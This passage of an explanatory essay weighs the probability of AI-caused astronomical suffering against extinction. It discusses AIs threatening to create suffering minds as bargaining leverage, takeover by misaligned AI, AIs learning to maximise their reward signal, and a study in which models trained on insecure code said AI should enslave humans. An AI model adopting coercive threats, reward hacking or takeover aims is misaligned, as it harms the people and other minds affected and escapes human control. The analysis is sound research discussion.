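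### Threats between powerful AIs

An AI could also create suffering deliberately, as a way to get something from another AI. The danger develops in five steps:

1. Several agents hold great power, and none can disarm the others.
2. One of them cares about suffering, and another does not.
3. The indifferent agent threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the other gives up resources or changes its behaviour.
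4. Bargaining fails.
5. The indifferent agent carries out the threat.

A threat that works creates no suffering, so the outcome depends on the last two steps. Skilled negotiators would normally have reason to avoid them, since carrying out a threat after it has failed uses resources and brings no direct gain. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example of how bargaining could still fail. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either sees the other's commitment, and their demands then add up to 120%. Similarly, one AI might bind itself to punish any refusal while its target binds itself to refuse.

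All five steps must occur, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 50% chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3%. At 20% each, it would be about 0.03%. The overall probability therefore depends heavily on the figures for the individual steps, and no one has published well-founded ones.

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably find ways to limit the damage. One way is for an AI to give its successor a surrogate goal, some new, harmless thing that the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal. Rivals would then threaten the new thing, and carrying out the threat would do much less harm. Rivals could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni worries that AIs or their developers might rule out such arrangements through hasty commitments. For example, a developer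 might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no humans alive to give that approval.

Compassion can make this danger worse, because threats to cause suffering work only on agents that care about it. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against giving an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering, which it would pursue if its main goal failed. If there were several superintelligences, this goal would give the others a reason to create suffering.

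The Center on Long-Term Risk made conflict its main research subject with Jesse Clifton's 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The centre explained in the preface that highly advanced AI might greatly increase the harm that threats can do, including large amounts of suffering. Mia Taylor's later *Measurement Research Agenda*, on how to measure dangerous traits in AI systems, still listed suffering that AIs create deliberately during conflict as the centre's primary concern.

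The Center on Long-Term Risk has since widened its focus. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also considered AIs that might cause suffering outside conflict, out of sadism, spite or a desire to punish, and stated that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely". A newer agenda on preventing malevolent AI has replaced that one. According to the centre's *Research* page, the newer agenda and DiGiovanni's together cover most of the centre's current work.

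Some of the evidence behind this shift comes from experiments. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models they had trained to write insecure computer code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, in up to half of cases. Some produced statements that AI should enslave humans. This shows that malicious behaviour can appear without anyone intending it, but not that a malicious AI would gain enough power to cause an s-risk or choose to create suffering on that scale.

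A single dominant AI would remove the danger of threats as long as it had no rivals. Control of Earth would not permanently rule out conflict, since, as Sotala points out, the AI might eventually meet another superintelligence in space. In a world with one supreme decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a singleton, a compassionate AI could also prevent most other s-risks, but an indifferent one could fill its territory with suffering subroutines without opposition.

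### Baumann's risk factors

Because individual scenarios are so speculative, Baumann also looks for conditions that would make many of them more likely or more severe. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, he names four:

- **Advanced technology**, especially the ability to colonise space or run simulations that contain sentient minds.
- **Too little effort to prevent s-risks**, whether because people are unaware of them, face strong competitive pressure or do not care.
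- **Weak security and law enforcement**, which would leave people or AIs free to harm others.
- **Deep divisions over values**, which would make compromise harder and conflict more likely.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because strengths in one area can make up for weaknesses in another. If few people cared about suffering but politics produced fair compromises, those few might still secure precautions that require little sacrifice. Basic rules against deliberate harm could prevent the worst outcomes in a divided society. The guess combines probability with severity, so it does not mean that an s-risk would be four times as likely.

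If Baumann is right that the factors compound, the pathways are not independent. Many would open together in a lawless, divided and technologically advanced world, and most would stay closed in a well-governed one. For the same individual probabilities, the chance of at least one s-risk is therefore lower than the independent calculation suggests. It also means that several s-risks could occur in the same future.

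Baumann suspects that strong defence may pose an even greater s-risk than strong offence. If powers in different galaxies could not attack each other, nobody could stop one of them from creating suffering within its own territory.

Baumann is less certain than Tomasik that space colonisation would be harmful. He argues that it could multiply suffering along with the number of sentient beings, but he does not consider it bad in itself, because it could also bring great benefits.

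## The view that extinction is far more likely

Many people who worry about AI accept that astronomical suffering is possible but expect extinction to be much more likely. 80,000 Hours guesses that an outcome worse than extinction is very unlikely, and far less likely than extinction itself, and gives this as one reason for working mainly on extinction. It also admits that it does not know, and that the probability is hard to tell because so few people study s-risks. The guess uses the narrower definition, so it does not cover futures that contain vastly more suffering than Earth's past but are still worth having.

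### Why extreme suffering might be rare

Agents generally pursue happiness and avoid suffering. 80,000 Hours thinks this asymmetry might keep s-risks low, since a future shaped by agents' choices should contain more of what they want. But the asymmetry only protects those with some power over their own lives, so it does little for farmed chickens, which also try to avoid suffering.

Ben West argues that better technology will make cruelty unnecessary, including cruelty towards the powerless. People will also pay a little to avoid cruelty. Some buy chocolate made without slave labour, while hardly anyone pays extra for chocolate made with it. As avoiding cruelty gets cheaper, this weak preference should prevent more of it.

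The argument is weaker where conscious minds are part of what people want. Someone who wanted a realistic historical game might find it easiest to fill it with characters who can suffer. If a civilisation could run 10^25 minds around one star and used a millionth of that capacity for painful simulations, 10^19 minds would suffer, about a hundred million times the number of humans who have ever lived. West's argument makes it less likely that most lives will be miserable, but cruelty would have to disappear almost completely to rule out an s-risk.

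*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) compares two hypothetical kinds of computing hardware. Hedonium would produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium as much pain. Shulman's default expectation is that the two would be equally efficient. If so, even a slight benevolent bias could make optimised pleasure exceed optimised suffering. For example, a civilisation that used 2% of its energy for hedonium and 1% for dolorium would create twice as much pleasure as pain. Far more people want to create bliss than agony. The worst pain may feel stronger than the best pleasure only because a fatal injury harmed our ancestors more than any single success could help them. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy that imbalance.

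Knutsson (2017) replies that the comparison may be meaningless, because nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain would be. It is like asking whether fear or pride takes more energy. Knutsson adds that even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain were equally efficient, the hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build. The Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, so there is no pleasure greater than contentment to match extreme agony.

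Shulman's argument also applies only to minds that someone builds for their feelings. Most of the scenarios Althaus, Gloor and Baumann describe involve by-products, such as suffering subroutines, that nobody wants for their own sake. And in the example above, the 1% used for dolorium would still cause astronomical suffering.

A different objection is that bad futures may be easier to reach than good ones. 80,000 Hours cites Anthony DiGiovanni for the idea that what makes a future bad is simpler than what makes it good. Extreme suffering is bad on almost any moral view, while a flourishing future may also need justice, beauty and other things besides happiness. A future that lacked several of these and contained some intense suffering could be worse than no future at all, even if the people in charge meant well. This argument, like Althaus and Gloor's similar point about the complexity of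 human values, concerns how to judge a future and is little help in estimating how much suffering there will be.

### Whether a misaligned AI would leave anyone to suffer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a misaligned AI to use up Earth's resources for some goal of its own and wipe out humanity in the process. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

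The argument is that failed alignment would usually give an AI goals that don't require people to exist, because a person is complicated to specify. The AI might learn to maximise its reward signal instead of doing what its makers wanted, or acquire a goal that nobody intended. If this is right, human survival would be evidence that alignment had worked.

Others expect partial successes. They think that few possible AIs would be fully aligned, and that many more would keep people alive but lack some important part of human values. Lacking just one or two parts might be enough to make life bad. Tomasik's near misses are among these partial successes.

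Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of success, everyone survives if it succeeds, and humanity has a 5% chance of surviving if it fails. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%. Misaligned AI accounts for 3.5 of those percentage points, so by Bayes' theorem, if humanity survives, there is about a 10% chance that AI is misaligned.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Chance of survival if it fails | Share of surviving futures with misaligned AI |
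|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% | 64% |
| 5% | 75% | 93% |

Survival is good evidence of alignment only for someone who thinks that alignment has a fair chance and that failure almost always kills everyone.

The 75% comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. (The table treats every failure of alignment as a takeover.) He expects such a takeover to kill about half of all people on average. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually control, so even a very weak preference for their survival might be enough to save them. Aliens who cared about humans might also offer the AI something in return for sparing them. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance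 that the AI would have at least a small motive of this kind.

Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from an AI's industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere. The rest comes from the violence of the takeover and from AIs that actively want to kill people. One reader found the argument reasonable but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and thinks humans would fight back rather than die passively as industry expanded around them.

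Greenblatt also considers fates worse than death. An AI might harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, which he thinks would probably be worse for the victims than dying. Training might also leave an AI with strong preferences about humans, which could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably far better than one optimised for suffering. He considers active motives to kill or harm people unlikely. He gives no separate probability for fates worse than death, but his figures for deaths include some of them, such as an AI rewiring people's brains against their will.

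Human survival in bad conditions on Earth would not by itself be an s-risk. An AI could still cause an s-risk after human extinction by creating new minds that suffer. Greenblatt explicitly excludes humans whom an AI might later simulate. Even if misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone, the probability of an s-risk is low only if such an AI would also create few suffering minds.

### What experts expect for digital minds

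Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Their median estimates were a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle, and a 20% probability that someone will have created one by 2030, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

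Caviola and Saad also asked whether the lives of these minds would be good or bad overall. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to judge all the digital minds in existence ten years later. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the median of 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4. One in five respondents expected welfare to be negative overall, but this does not mean that respondents put the probability of negative welfare at 20%.

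The optimists expected designers to aim for happiness, partly because happy minds might be more productive, and thought digital minds might be able to change their own unpleasant states. The pessimists worried about neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Opinions also varied widely on whether humans would create such minds on purpose. The median estimate was that people would deliberately create 37% of them, so many may exist whose welfare nobody had planned.

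The forecasts only modestly support the sceptics' view. Overall welfare can be positive while many minds suffer. Caviola and Saad told respondents to ignore minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human, which would exclude many suffering subroutines. The forecast scale is also far from astronomical. The median respondent expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans, about 1% of all the humans who have ever lived, within five years of the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important.

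### Comparing the numbers

There are many more published estimates for extinction from AI than for s-risks. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thinks the chance is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century.

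Surveys give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts in May and June 2026 about the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, leaving AI still only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited in the forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, found a median of about 5% among AI researchers for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

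None of these sources gives a separate probability for an s-risk. Some people in online discussions informally guess that it is a tenth of the probability of extinction, but this figure is not based on a model. Another informal guess is a tenth of the probability that several powerful AIs will emerge at about the same time.

| Who | Event | Condition | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | None | Ten years from 2026 | Over 10% |
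| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None stated | None stated | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Slow progress to 2030 | By 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Rapid progress to 2030 | By 2100 | 10% |
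| Greenblatt | All humans die | Takeover by misaligned AI | Within 300 years of takeover | About 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | Outcome worse than extinction | None stated | None stated | Much less likely than extinction |
| Daniel (2017) | S-risk | None stated | None stated | Not much less likely than extinction from AI |
| Informal guess | S-risk | None stated | None stated | A tenth of extinction risk |

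Hubinger and Hinton estimate the probability of the same event, though Hinton's range doesn't specify a time period. Hubinger's figure can also be compared with the survey, because any AI catastrophe that quickly killed everyone would also kill more than 10% of people. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave this broader event only a 5% chance by 2050, so Hubinger is much more pessimistic. Greenblatt's 25% is conditional on takeover, so it has to be multiplied by the probability of takeover before it can be compared with the other estimates. Someone who put that probability at 20% would get a 5% chance of extinction through takeover.

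Amodei's 25% fits neither group because he does not specify what "badly" means. *Varieties of Doom* similarly criticizes "p(doom)", the popular term for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, for combining outcomes less bad than death with outcomes worse than death. A high p(doom) could therefore include some s-risks.

The last three rows are rankings, not independent measurements. 80,000 Hours and Daniel disagree about the ranking, partly because 80,000 Hours considers only outcomes worse than extinction. Applying the guess of one tenth to Hinton's range would give a 1–2% probability of an s-risk, but that figure is no better founded than the guess.

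### How a probability becomes a priority

A less likely risk can still deserve more attention if it is bad enough. Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, sets priorities by comparing a person's expected ratio, E, with their normative ratio, N. For someone who cares only about happiness and suffering, an E of 1,000 means they expect 1,000 times as much happiness as suffering, and an N of 100 means they think one unit of suffering matters as much as 100 units of happiness.

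To estimate N, Althaus suggests asking people to imagine a new world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and then asking how many happy people there would have to be for the world to be worth creating. Higher answers suggest a higher N, although a person's answer may change with the kind of suffering and the wording of the question.

The case for preventing extinction gets stronger the further E rises above N, and the case for preventing s-risks or otherwise improving the future's quality gets stronger the further E falls below N. Preventing s-risks can still take priority when E is larger than N.

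Suppose extinction has a probability of 10%, an s-risk 1%, and a good future 89%. The good future contains 100 units of happiness, the s-risk 100 units of suffering, and extinction neither. E is then 89. If people prevent extinction, the future is good or an s-risk in the same proportion as before, 89 to 1. If they prevent the s-risk, the future is good. The benefit of removing each risk entirely is:

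- **Extinction:** 0.10 × (89 × 100 − 100N) / 90
- **S-risk:** 0.01 × (100 + 100N)

| N | Benefit of removing extinction risk | Benefit of removing the s-risk | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 2 | Extinction |
| 20 | 7.7 | 21 | S-risk |

The order changes at an N of 8. A person with an N of 20 would still consider the future worth having, since E is 89, but would gain more by preventing the s-risk. If the s-risk contained 1,000 units of suffering, preventing it would come first even at an N of 1, by 11 to 8.8.

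These results assume that both risks are equally easy to reduce. Althaus notes that anyone making a real decision must also consider how tractable and neglected each problem is, and whether people with different values can reach a compromise. If a year's work could remove 1% of the extinction risk but only 0.1% of the s-risk, the person with an N of 20 would do more good by working on extinction (0.077 versus 0.021).
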